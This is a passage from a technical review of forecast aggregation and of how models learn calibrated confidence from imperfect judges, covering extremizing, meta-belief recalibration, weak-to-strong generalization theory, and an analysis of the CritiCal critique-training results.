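The rule also shows that moving a forecast towards the nearer of 0% and 100% can be a mistake. If an event has a base rate of 10% and two people with separate evidence each say 30%, both have found evidence for the event, and their combined evidence justifies a forecast of about 62%. Extremizing away from 50% would instead lower their average of 30%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) therefore recommend moving the average away from the base rate.

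Even when forecasters' observations are independent, their forecasts alone do not determine the right combined forecast. Satopää and colleagues show this with an example, filled in here with specific details. Cases come in four equally common types, and the event has a chance of 80% in type A, 60% in types B and C, and 40% in type D. One forecaster can tell only whether a case belongs to A or B, and the other only whether it belongs to A or C. In a case of type A, both say 70%, but the right answer is 80%. If the four chances are instead 40%, 100%, 100% and 0%, both forecasters give the same forecasts as before in every case and are still calibrated, but when both say 70% the right answer is 40%. Only a record of outcomes for each pair of forecasts can distinguish the two situations. Foster and Hart's combination rule collects such a record, but it needs many outcomes.

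With less data, one has to assume something about how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Satopää and colleagues model the evidence as a pool of positive and negative particles. The event happens if the pool's total is positive, and each forecaster sees only the total of some part of the pool. The best amount of extremizing then depends on how much the parts overlap. The researchers also distinguish the forecast that someone with all the forecasters' evidence would make from the best forecast that can be derived from the stated probabilities. A corrector who sees only the probabilities can't in general do better than the second.

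### Does the combination beat the best individual?

It is easy to read these results as saying that a corrected combination beats every source that went into it. The arithmetic of averaging promises less. If forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ have the average *q*, and the outcome is *z*, then

$$(q - z)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (p_i - z)^2 - \frac1n\sum_i (p_i - q)^2.$$

The squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual forecasts, and the gap grows as the forecasters disagree more. The best individual forecast can still have a smaller error than the average. If three people give an event probabilities of 70%, 90% and 20% and it happens, their average forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.16. That is better than the three people's mean of 0.25 but much worse than the 0.01 of the person who said 90%.

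Over many events, the average of two forecasters beats the better one only if their mean squared disagreement is more than twice the gap between their Brier scores. A and B had scores of 0.16 and 0.15, so their mean squared disagreement of 0.19 was well above the required 0.02. If two forecasters give very similar forecasts, their average won't beat the better one unless their scores are almost equal.

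Turner and colleagues compared their methods with the simple average and with one another, so their 26.7% doesn't show whether the combination beat the best volunteer. The same is true of the best-known success in this field, the Good Judgment Project. Led by psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, the project won a forecasting tournament that the US government funded from 2010. *Forecasting Tournaments* describes its win over the simple average of the crowd, and credits training, teamwork and the selection of talented forecasters as well as better formulas for combining forecasts.

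Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, used that project's data, with 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 questions. The combined forecast used the most recent 72% of forecasts on each question, gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often, and extremized the result with a power of 1.5. It reached an AUROC of 0.985, while the best of the statistical models Martin built to improve on it reached 0.940. Extremizing with a fixed power doesn't change the order of the forecasts and so doesn't change the AUROC, which means the 0.985 is evidence only for the pooling and weighting. Martin didn't compare the combined forecast with the best individual either.

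*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* comes closer to the question, using data from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each of 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, an employee of the site ranked the forecasters by their earlier record and took the best 5, 10 and so on up to 30. The selected group almost always did worse than the median of the whole crowd, and the best five did worse even than the crowd without them. Metaculus's own formula, which weights people by past performance and extremizes, mostly beat both the selected group and the crowd's median.

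This is evidence against relying on a few top forecasters, but Metaculus scores forecasts over the whole life of a question, which favors a large crowd that keeps updating over five people whose forecasts go out of date. The ranking also rewarded participation as well as accuracy. The analysis compared the crowd only with groups of at least five, so it doesn't show how the single best forecaster would have done. A commenter on the analysis cites a 2014 study of 90 data sets in which selected crowds did slightly better than full ones.

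The most direct comparison with the best individual uses language models. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 models that had forecast real events into 16 overlapping groups. The models in each group had over a thousand questions in common. In every group, they set aside the model with the best Brier score and formed all pairs of the weaker ones, 1,121 pairs across the groups. They fitted two weights for each pair on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

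With fitted weights, a pair matched or beat both of its members in 96% of cases, compared with 66% for a simple average. Beating a stronger model from outside the pair was much harder. Only 28% of the weighted pairs matched or beat the best model in their group, and only 6% did so with a simple average. At least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups, but Peng and colleagues used the test results to find the winning pair, and with about 70 pairs per group, some will do well by luck. They also used the test results to choose the best model, which makes the benchmark harder to beat.

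The weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could correct a general tendency to forecast too high or too low, as *δ* does. Some of the advantage over the two members may come from this correction rather than from combining them. Peng and colleagues found that correcting individual models could not, in general, account for the successes against the best model.

Calibration was easier to improve than accuracy. The combined forecast had an ECE at least as low as the best model's in 69% of the pairs, but matched its Brier score in 28%. The best model was the one with the best Brier score, so it was not necessarily the best calibrated in its group. Still, the difference is what one would expect if combining and correcting weak sources fixes their probabilities more easily than it adds missing knowledge.

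A weaker source can also improve a stronger one. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a language-model system that did worse than the prediction-market consensus on a set of market questions. Combining its forecasts with the consensus did better than the consensus alone. The system's forecasts must have contained information that the market price did not reflect, or had different errors.

### When everyone starts from the same wrong belief

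Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, writes this as a limit. Suppose that everyone has seen the same shared information, which points to a probability *s*, and that each person also has private information that is right on average about the true probability *θ*. If people give their private information a weight of *ω*, then the average forecast of a very large crowd approaches

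$$(1 - \omega)s + \omega\theta.$$

If forecasters give equal weight to shared information that points to 80% and private information that averages out to the true probability of 40%, the crowd's average settles at 60% however many people join. Extremizing increases the error because it pushes the 60% further up. The same problem arises with model judges whose errors are correlated.

Peker and Wilkening (2025), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, propose a way to estimate the crowd's shared starting belief without any past outcomes. They ask each person for a forecast and for a guess at the average forecast of the others, and use the guesses to estimate that belief. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance is unknown*, had already used such guesses to decide how much weight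 to give each forecaster.

Suppose a crowd starts at 70% for some statement, and everyone knows that the average forecast will be 76% if the statement is true and 56% if it is false. A person who believes the statement with probability *p* should expect the others to average

$$0.76p + 0.56(1 - p) = 0.56 + 0.20p.$$

Someone who forecasts 40% expects the others' forecasts to average 64%, and someone who forecasts 90% expects them to average 74%. Only someone who forecasts 70%, whose private evidence has not moved them from the starting belief, expects the others' average to equal their own forecast. So the analyst fits a straight line relating people's guesses of the others' average to their own forecasts, and finds the point where the two are equal. This recovers the starting belief if private evidence is, on average, equally strong in both directions relative to that belief.

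The correction then moves the average away from this point instead of away from 50%. If $L$ is the log odds of the average forecast and $L_0$ is the log odds of the estimated starting point, the new log odds are $L + \gamma(L - L_0)$. Suppose the statement is false, the estimated starting point is 70%, and the crowd averages 56%. With $\gamma = 2$, extremizing away from 50% raises the forecast to 67%. Extremizing away from 70% lowers it to 27%, because an average below the starting point is a sign that people's private evidence was against the statement.

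A preliminary version of the paper, Peker and Wilkening (2022), has results for 910 tasks, some of which repeated a statement with new participants. People judged scientific statements, claims about American football, the prices of artworks, and whether a US state's largest city is its capital, as in "Jacksonville is the capital city of Florida". Slightly fewer than half of the statements were true, but the estimated starting beliefs were mostly above 50%. The average forecast was above 50% for 263 of the 473 false statements, and ordinary extremizing would have made all of those forecasts worse.

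The correction, using the estimated starting belief, moved forecasts in the right direction for 433 of the 473 false statements. Its forecasts were also better calibrated than ordinary extremized averages, which overestimated how often statements were true. But it moved forecasts in the wrong direction for 167 of the 437 true statements, compared with 21 for ordinary extremizing. Over all 910 tasks, it chose the right direction 77% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary extremizing. If both methods' success rates on true and false statements stayed the same, ordinary extremizing would be right more often whenever fewer than about 41% of the statements were false.

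## Theory of learning from a judge that makes mistakes

The average of a crowd's forecasts can be more accurate than its members' forecasts because people make different mistakes. A learner with a single judge can benefit in a similar way by fitting one simple rule to thousands of verdicts, provided the judge's mistakes vary among cases that look alike to the learner. For example, if the judge wrongly accepts one answer and wrongly rejects a very similar one, a simple rule can't reproduce both mistakes.

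Correcting a forecaster from its record requires true outcomes, so the method is harder to apply when the learner sees only a judge's verdicts. The learner can still improve on its judge if the judge's errors are random, the judge has the answer key, the learner knows things the judge does not, or the learner cannot reproduce some of the judge's errors.

### Random errors average out

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey the automatic judges that decide which answers earn a model a reward in training. They call an error random if it does not depend on the question or the answer, once we fix whether the answer is correct. Two numbers then describe the judge: the share *a* of wrong answers that it accepts and the share *b* of right answers that it rejects. Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being right, given everything the learner can tell about it. The judge accepts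 it with probability

$$q = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

If the learner minimizes its Brier score against the verdicts, and sees enough of them, its confidence approaches *q*.

Suppose a judge is always certain, but misjudges a random 20% of right answers and a random 20% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, then 80% of those it accepts are right, and so are 20% of those it rejects. It labels the accepted answers 100% and the rejected ones 0%, so both labels are off by 20 points and its ECE is 0.20.

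A learner that predicts this judge's verdicts will output 0.2 + 0.6*p*. That is 20% when an answer has no chance of being right, 50% when the chance is 50%, and 80% when the answer is certainly right, so the error is 20 points at both ends and zero in the middle. If *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average error is 10 points. The learner's ECE is then half the judge's, even though no true outcomes were used to train it.

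Noise in the verdicts slows learning. For answers with an even chance of being right, this learner needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many verdicts as true outcomes to estimate that chance equally well. With *a* and *b* both at 45%, it would need 100 times as many. If *a* + *b* is 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right.

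### Calibrated to the judge or to the world

The learner in this example is perfectly calibrated to the judge's verdicts, but not to whether the answers are right. When it reports 68% confidence, the judge accepts 68% of the answers, but 80% of them are right. A test that treated the judge's verdicts as the truth would give the learner an ECE of zero.

Such a learner overstates its chance of being right when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*) and understates it when *p* is above that point. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which a language model judging mathematics answers had error rates of 33.6% for *a* and 16.2% for *b*. If those errors were random, a learner trained on the model's verdicts would be overconfident about answers with less than a 67% chance of being right and underconfident about the rest.

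Someone who knows the error rates can undo the distortion by solving the formula for *p*:

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

Rogan and Gladen used this inversion in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) use it to estimate a model's overall accuracy. Both estimate *a* and *b* from a small set of answers with known outcomes. The same inversion works for each confidence level separately. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) similarly corrects a classifier's probabilities after training on noisy labels.

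| Source of the confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts (100% or 0%) | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Learner predicting the verdicts | 0.10 | 0.180 |
| Learner after inverting the formula | 0 | 0.167 |
| Judge's verdicts relabelled 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.160 |

The last row of the table shows that the judge has the better Brier score after both have had their labels corrected. The learner is better calibrated, but it doesn't have the evidence that the judge's verdict provides about a particular answer. Random errors alone can explain why a learner has a lower ECE than its judge, but not why it would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

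The inversion doesn't need many true outcomes if the judge is reasonably good. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers to check, the estimates of *a* and *b* in the example each have a standard error of four points. If the estimate of *a* is 24% instead of 20%, a learner that should output 50% outputs 46%. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when 1 − *a* − *b* is small. If both rates are 45%, overestimating *a* by one standard error makes the learner output almost 0% instead of 50%.

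The correction can also be made during training, by changing the score instead of the final confidence. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) describes scores that use a noisy verdict but have the same average as a proper score based on the truth. For the judge that errs 20% of the time, a confidence of 90% gets a penalty of −0.257 if the judge accepts the answer and 1.077 if it rejects it. These penalties average 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, the same as the ordinary Brier penalties.

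Both corrections depend on error rates that can change as the learner improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a judge without an answer key accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's. Rates estimated early in training would be badly out of date by the end.

### A judge with the answer key

A judge that has the answer key and uses it properly makes no errors, so *a* and *b* are zero and *q* equals *p*. The learner's best prediction of the verdict is then its own chance of being right.

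Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove this for any privileged information, including information that leaves the judge uncertain. Let *X* be what the learner sees, *K* the privileged information and *Z* the outcome. If the judge's confidence is the true probability given both *X* and *K*, the best prediction of it from *X* alone, measured by squared error, is its average over the possible values of *K*:

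$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[\Pr(Z=1 \mid X, K) \mid X\bigr] = \Pr(Z=1 \mid X).$$

Suppose a learner answers 70 out of 100 similar questions correctly but can't tell which ones. The judge assigns 100% to those 70 answers and 0% to the other 30. The learner's best prediction is 70% every time, which is also the right confidence. Its average squared error is still 0.21 per question, and more training on these verdicts won't reduce it unless the learner gets better at telling which of its answers are correct.

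This argument doesn't depend on the judge's confidence in its own unaided answers, but it does require the judge to assess the learner's answers, including the wrong ones. In on-policy distillation, the learner instead imitates, word by word, the probabilities of a teacher that has privileged information, often a copy of the same model that has seen a correct solution. The teacher's confidence then reflects how well the model does with help, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this overstates, on average, how well the model will do without help.

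The loss function matters too. On-policy distillation commonly minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the simplest case, where confidence is just the probability of writing the word "correct", this leads the learner to the average of the teacher's log odds rather than the average of its probabilities. If the teacher gives 99% on 70 questions and 1% on 30, the learner ends up at 86% instead of 70%. If the teacher gives 99.9% and 0.1%, the learner ends up at 94%. So the more certain the teacher is, the more overconfident the learner becomes, even when the teacher is right every time.

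### Knowledge that the judge lacks

A learner may recognize differences between answers that its judge can't detect. Suppose the judge makes random errors, accepting 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. The learner can tell the two kinds of answer apart perfectly but doesn't know that the judge is supposed to reward right ones. Given enough verdicts, it will learn that the judge accepts one kind slightly more often, and it will output 55% for the right answers and 45% for the wrong ones.

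The learner's AUROC is 1, compared with 0.55 for the judge. But its ECE is 0.45, as bad as the judge's, because it is still calibrated to the judge. It could learn the right distinction from the verdicts, but not how reliable that distinction is. A few true outcomes would correct the two labels to 100% and 0%.

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that a learner can also surpass its judge when the judge's errors are not random. In the paper's mathematical model, the judge learns a yes-or-no task from a small number of true labels, does barely better than guessing, and then labels a much larger set of cases for the learner. Both use many features of each case, but the features that determine the true label stand out more for the learner. The learner's accuracy approaches 100% if it gets enough of the judge's labels, though with too few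 it does no better than guessing.

This happens because the judge's labels lean slightly towards the truth in every part of the data, while its errors are spread thinly over a huge number of irrelevant features. With enough labels, the small lean adds up, and the irrelevant features have little influence on the learner's predictions for new cases. In some versions of the model, the learner succeeds with many of the judge's imperfect labels but would have failed if trained directly on the judge's small set of true labels. Wu and Sahai's result is about accuracy, though, and doesn't imply that the learner would be well calibrated.

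### Errors the learner cannot represent

Many judges are fixed rules or models that always give the same verdict on the same case. Their errors aren't strictly random, but the learner may lack the features to reproduce them.

Suppose a learner's answers are right 80% of the time in algebra and 40% in geometry, regardless of length. The judge is 20 points too confident about long answers and exactly right about short ones. If half of the answers in each subject are long, the judge's mean squared error, measured from the true probabilities, is 0.02. A learner that can distinguish algebra from geometry but not long answers from short ones can best fit the judge's labels by predicting 90% for algebra and 50% for geometry. This lowers the error to 0.01 because the learner's predictions keep the judge's average overconfidence of ten points but not the error that varied with length.

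The learner's confidence also differs from the judge's by ten points on every answer, a mean squared difference of 0.01. This "misfit" equals the improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove the general result

$$\text{learner's error} \le \text{judge's error} - \text{misfit},$$

where all three terms are mean squared differences. If the errors are distances from the true probabilities, the same inequality holds for Brier scores, since the unpredictable part of the outcomes adds the same amount to both.

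The proof represents each possible set of predictions as a point and limits the learner to a certain region. Training takes the learner to the point in that region closest to the judge. Suppose the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and includes the truth. The learner could then move straight towards the truth without leaving the region, but this can't bring it closer to the judge, because it is already as close as possible. So the directions from the learner to the truth and to the judge form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from judge to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

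The convexity condition holds if training changes only the last linear layer of a network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and partly relaxes the convexity condition. But if training can change all the weights of a large model, the model may fit the judge's errors almost perfectly. The misfit is then close to zero, and the theorem guarantees almost no improvement.

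In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) give a different condition, which doesn't require convexity. Their judge labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise left it unlabelled. A learner that counts words could copy this rule exactly. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of a text, so that paraphrases get similar features.

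When the rule mislabels a review, it often labels close paraphrases correctly. A learner that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the mistake without also getting those paraphrases wrong. Among negative reviews containing the key words, the rule was wrong on 11% and the learner on only 4%, in the worst of five training runs. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong on 33% and the learner on 35%. Lang and colleagues had measured how well the mislabelled reviews were connected to correctly labelled ones, and found a much weaker connection for the positive reviews.

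### Imitating many experts

A model that imitates many people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. In one case it reached a rating of 1500 after imitating players rated 1000. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways this can happen.

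The simplest way for a learner to become more accurate than the experts it learns from is for their mistakes to cancel, which requires uncorrelated errors. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text by simulated experts writing about fictional people and places. Each expert was right about 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it drew answers at random according to its own probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

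Read as confidence, the model's probabilities were severely underconfident. It gave the right answer a probability of about 20% on average, since that is how often a randomly drawn answer was right, but its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. The model had learned how many experts give each answer, which was usually enough to find the right answer but not to tell how likely that answer was to be right.

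If non-experts share the same misconceptions, a majority vote won't help, but the model can still learn each subject from those who know it. This requires experts to write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, or 70% overall. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a model that imitates the mixture is right 82% of the time. If each writes equally about both fields, the model is right 70% of the time, no better than either of them.

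The model can also combine facts when no single expert knows all of them. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required one fact from each of two experts' areas. They used a larger model for this test, and it answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly.

A single judge offers fewer of these opportunities. Its random errors can still cancel across similar cases, and the learner may combine what it learned from different verdicts. But where the judge has a consistent misconception, the learner has no better-informed source to follow.

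### Systematic errors become part of the lesson

An error is systematic if it depends on something about the question or answer, such as its length or format. If the learner can detect that property, the best prediction of the verdict includes the error. Suppose a judge never rejects a right answer, but accepts 10% of short wrong answers and 50% of long wrong ones. When an answer has an even chance of being right, the learner's confidence will be 55% if the answer is short and 75% if it is long.

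More verdicts from this judge make the learner more certain of the pattern, and correcting with the average error rates doesn't remove it. With an average *a* of 30%, the inversion turns 55% into 36% for short answers and 75% into 64% for long ones. The average is now correct, but the learner is still more confident in long answers for no good reason. Fixing this requires separate error rates for short and long answers, so someone has to suspect that length matters.

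Real judges make many errors of this kind. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that checks answers against checklists of required elements. The judge accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, compared with about three if the errors had been spread evenly.

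Asking a judge the same question again reveals only some of its errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), language-model judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time at a setting that makes their output fairly random, while different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. Averaging a judge's repeated verdicts removes its instability but leaves its biases, such as favoring the first of two answers. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds that a judge can score above 0.95 for consistency with itself and still have a severe bias of this sort.

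### How far calibration can move from the judge's

The more closely a learner imitates its judge, the more of the judge's miscalibration one would expect it to inherit. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, express this as a bound. Let *D* be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's predictions from the judge's, a measure of disagreement that is zero when the two always agree. For yes-or-no questions, their theorem becomes

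$$\text{ECE}_{\text{judge}} - \sqrt{1-e^{-D}} \;\le\; \text{ECE}_{\text{learner}} \;\le\; \text{ECE}_{\text{judge}} + \sqrt{1-e^{-D}}.$$

If the judge says 80% on every case and the learner says 74%, *D* is about 0.01 and its square root is about 0.10. If the judge's ECE is 0.20, the learner's must then be between 0.10 and 0.30. The bound is loose here, since changing every confidence by six points can't change the ECE by more than 0.06. The bound also allows the learner's ECE to be higher or lower than the judge's, so disagreement with the judge makes better calibration possible but doesn't guarantee it.

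Yao and colleagues state the theorem for any pair of models, but it also requires that the judge and learner sort the cases into the same groups and differ only in the probabilities they assign to those groups. Otherwise, a tiny disagreement can change the ECE enormously. If rainy and dry days alternate, a judge who always gives a 50% chance of rain has an ECE of zero. A learner who says 51% before rain and 49% before dry weather has an ECE of 0.49, although *D* is only 0.0002 and the bound would allow no more than 0.014. This learner distinguishes rainy days from dry ones, which the judge can't do, but its probabilities are much too close to 50%. The theorem therefore applies when a learner only changes the judge's probabilities, and doesn't cover a learner that adds knowledge of its own.

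In their experiments, Yao and colleagues trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to predict which of two replies people had preferred for being harmless. The smallest model in each family learned from human labels and then acted as the judge, labelling new examples for the larger models. Both judges were already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.042 for GPT-2 and 0.049 for Pythia. Larger learners tended to have a higher ECE, and the smallest Pythia model was the best calibrated of its family.

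With longer training, the learners imitated the judge more closely, and their accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) both fell towards the judge's. The largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than its judge. As Yao and colleagues used larger judges, the learners' ECE fell and then rose. A learner can surpass its judge in accuracy without surpassing it in calibration, especially if the judge is already well calibrated.

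### Why unlabelled cases cannot show whether training helped

Charikar and colleagues' theorem assumes that the learner can represent the truth. Under that assumption, it seems to offer a way to measure improvement without any true outcomes, since anyone can compute the misfit from the two sets of predictions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that without the assumption, the same predictions are compatible with either an improvement or a loss.

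Their example is easier to follow with its numbers rescaled to probabilities. Each answer has three independent properties, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The judge's confidence, in percent, is 50 + 20*u* + 10*z* + 10*v*. The learner can detect *u* and *z* but not *v*, so after training on the judge's labels, its confidence is 50 + 20*u* + 10*z*. We can compare two possible worlds that differ only in how often the answers are right.

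| True chance of being right, in percent | Judge's squared error | Learner's squared error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 5*u* + 10*v* | 0.0325 | 0.0425 | −0.01 |
| 50 − 5*u* − 10*v* | 0.1125 | 0.0825 | +0.03 |

In the first world, the judge was right about *v*, and the learner lost that information. In the second, the judge had the effect of *v* backwards, and the learner dropped an error. The answers, the judge's confidence and the learner's confidence are identical in both worlds, so we can't use them to tell which world is real. Even with unlimited unlabelled cases, any method for deciding whether training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

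Li and Cai also show that a judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a learner trained on it will do. In another of their examples, the judges have the same average squared error of 5 in two worlds, but the learner's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The results differ because the learner can represent the largest part of the judges' error in only one of the worlds. Choosing the most accurate judge can therefore mean choosing one whose errors the learner will copy in full.

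In the rescaled example, comparing the two Brier scores on about 100 answers with known outcomes would identify the right world more than 95% of the time. The number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the improvement, so detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many. Li and Cai prove their results for squared error and for learners whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and test them only on synthetic data. It is still unknown how many outcomes would be needed for a fully fine-tuned language model.

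## Experiments that train a model on a teacher's critiques of its confidence

In the theory of learning from an imperfect judge, the learner is trained to predict the judge's verdicts. In *CritiCal*, the source of the result with GPT-4o, Zong and colleagues instead fine-tune a learner to write the judge's comments on its answers. They then test it on a different task, in which it answers new questions and states its confidence without writing any critique. Nothing in the training forces that confidence to match the judge's verdicts, so it is not obvious that the method should work.

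### How the training works

The learner first answers 2,000 questions and gives a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer. GPT-4o then reads the question, the learner's response and the reference solution. It writes a critique stating whether the confidence is appropriate, too high or too low, and briefly explaining why. Under its instructions, GPT-4o should expect low confidence for an incorrect answer and also consider how clear and strong the learner's reasoning is. If the learner is 95% sure of a wrong answer, for example, GPT-4o might write that 95% is too high because the argument skipped a step. Zong and colleagues then fine-tune the learner to produce this critique from the question and its own response.

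In a second version, the learner states its uncertainty instead of its confidence, so that 20% uncertainty corresponds to 80% confidence.

The experiments trained two learners of about the same size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. The three tests were ComparisonQA (single-step factual questions), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts), and MATH-Perturb.

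Zong and colleagues compared training on critiques with three alternatives. In self-critique, the learner gets no training and reviews its response before giving a new answer and confidence. The other two methods fine-tune the learner on numerical confidence targets. One uses 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, and the other uses 80% and 20%.

### Critiques compared with numerical targets

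The results for the DeepSeek learner, when asked for its confidence, were as follows.

| Method | StrategyQA accuracy | StrategyQA ECE | MATH-Perturb accuracy | MATH-Perturb ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.5% | 0.261 | 65.1% | 0.480 |
| Self-critique | 57.6% | 0.278 | 65.1% | 0.516 |
| Targets of 0% and 100% | 61.1% | 0.242 | 66.5% | 0.487 |
| Targets of 20% and 80% | 61.1% | 0.235 | 65.7% | 0.467 |
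| Critiques from GPT-4o | 66.8% | 0.176 | 69.1% | 0.432 |

Critiques gave the lowest ECE on both reasoning tests. They made no useful difference on ComparisonQA, where the ECE was 0.326 before training and 0.333 after. Zong and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives the judge more to comment on.

Self-critique made this learner's calibration slightly worse. When Zong and colleagues tried it over several rounds and on more tests, it helped somewhat in mathematics but not on factual questions. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), who introduced training on critiques in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had similar trouble when they asked a model to critique and revise its own solutions. The model missed errors, flagged correct solutions as wrong, and did worse than when it simply answered.

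Zong and colleagues also trained both learners on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no factual questions, and tested them on MATH-Perturb. Critiques of the factual answers worked about as well as critiques of mathematics. The DeepSeek learner had an ECE of 0.434 after training on StrategyQA and 0.432 after training on mathematics. When it stated its uncertainty instead, training on StrategyQA gave better calibration on the mathematics test, with an ECE of 0.375 compared with 0.405.

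Two learners, two ways of asking, two training sets and two kinds of numerical target give 16 comparisons between critiques and numerical targets on MATH-Perturb. Critiques had lower ECE and higher AUROC in all 16. The comparisons reuse the same test questions and trained models, so they are far from 16 independent results, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be noise. Zong and colleagues also say that numerical training transfers badly, but their figures hardly support this. Models trained on targets of 20% and 80% did slightly worse after training on the other subject, with ECE 0.006 to 0.017 higher. Those trained on targets of 0% and 100% did slightly better in three of four cases.

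The numerical targets were also a fairly weak baseline. Suppose a learner gets 70% of some group of questions right and can't tell which ones. Training it on targets of 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones teaches it to write "100%" about 70% of the time and "0%" about 30% of the time. If it then writes whichever is more likely, it will claim complete certainty every time. A target of 70% would avoid this, but someone has to estimate it, usually by having the learner answer each question many times. Zong and colleagues give the need for this repeated sampling as a reason for using critiques. Their results therefore favor critiques over targets of 0% and 100%, but leave open how critiques would compare with well-estimated targets.

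How the learner is trained on the critiques seems to matter little. Zong and colleagues tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They used GPT-4o's critique as the preferred response and the learner's own critique as the rejected one. When they asked for confidence, the ECE on StrategyQA was 0.181 with DPO and 0.179 with ordinary fine-tuning, and on ComparisonQA it was 0.192 with DPO and 0.194 with fine-tuning. Their DPO results for uncertainty on StrategyQA are unusable because the accuracy, ECE and AUROC are identical to those for ComparisonQA. The row was probably copied by mistake, since an accuracy of 69.61% doesn't correspond to a whole number of right answers out of the 229 StrategyQA questions.

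### Did the learner surpass GPT-4o?

The two learners, three tests and two ways of asking give twelve comparisons with GPT-4o, the teacher. GPT-4o was better calibrated in ten of them. The trained DeepSeek learner had the lower ECE in the other two, both on MATH-Perturb. Its ECE was 0.405 against GPT-4o's 0.521 when they stated uncertainty, and 0.432 against 0.526 when they stated confidence. This learner already had a lower ECE than GPT-4o before it saw any critiques, at 0.473 and 0.480 respectively.

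The two wins rest on few questions, apparently 230. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made an easy and a hard variation of each of 279 problems from an older test called MATH. Of these problems, 115 came from the part of MATH reserved for testing, which gives 230 variations. Every accuracy that Zong and colleagues report for a trained learner on this test matches a whole number of right answers out of 230, such as 159 for the 69.1%. This also suggests that each figure comes from a single run, since an average over several runs would rarely match a whole number.

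With 230 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for an accuracy of 69% and roughly 0.03 for an ECE. If GPT-4o answered the same 230 questions, its ECE exceeded the learner's by about 2.6 standard errors for uncertainty and 2.1 for confidence. These two gaps would be fair evidence on their own, but they are the best two of twelve comparisons.

The figures for the untrained learner seem to come from a different set of questions than the 230 used to test the trained models. Its accuracies, 62.54% and 65.05%, don't correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 230. They match 349 and 363 right answers out of 558, the number of variations of all 279 problems. The self-critique results also fit 558. Zong and colleagues may have left out the other 328 variations when testing the trained models because the original problems were in MATH's training set. The drop in ECE from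 0.480 to 0.432 and the rise in accuracy from 65.1% to 69.1% therefore partly reflect a change of test. Comparisons among the trained models aren't affected. GPT-4o's accuracy of 44.5% fits neither total, so it is unclear which questions it answered.

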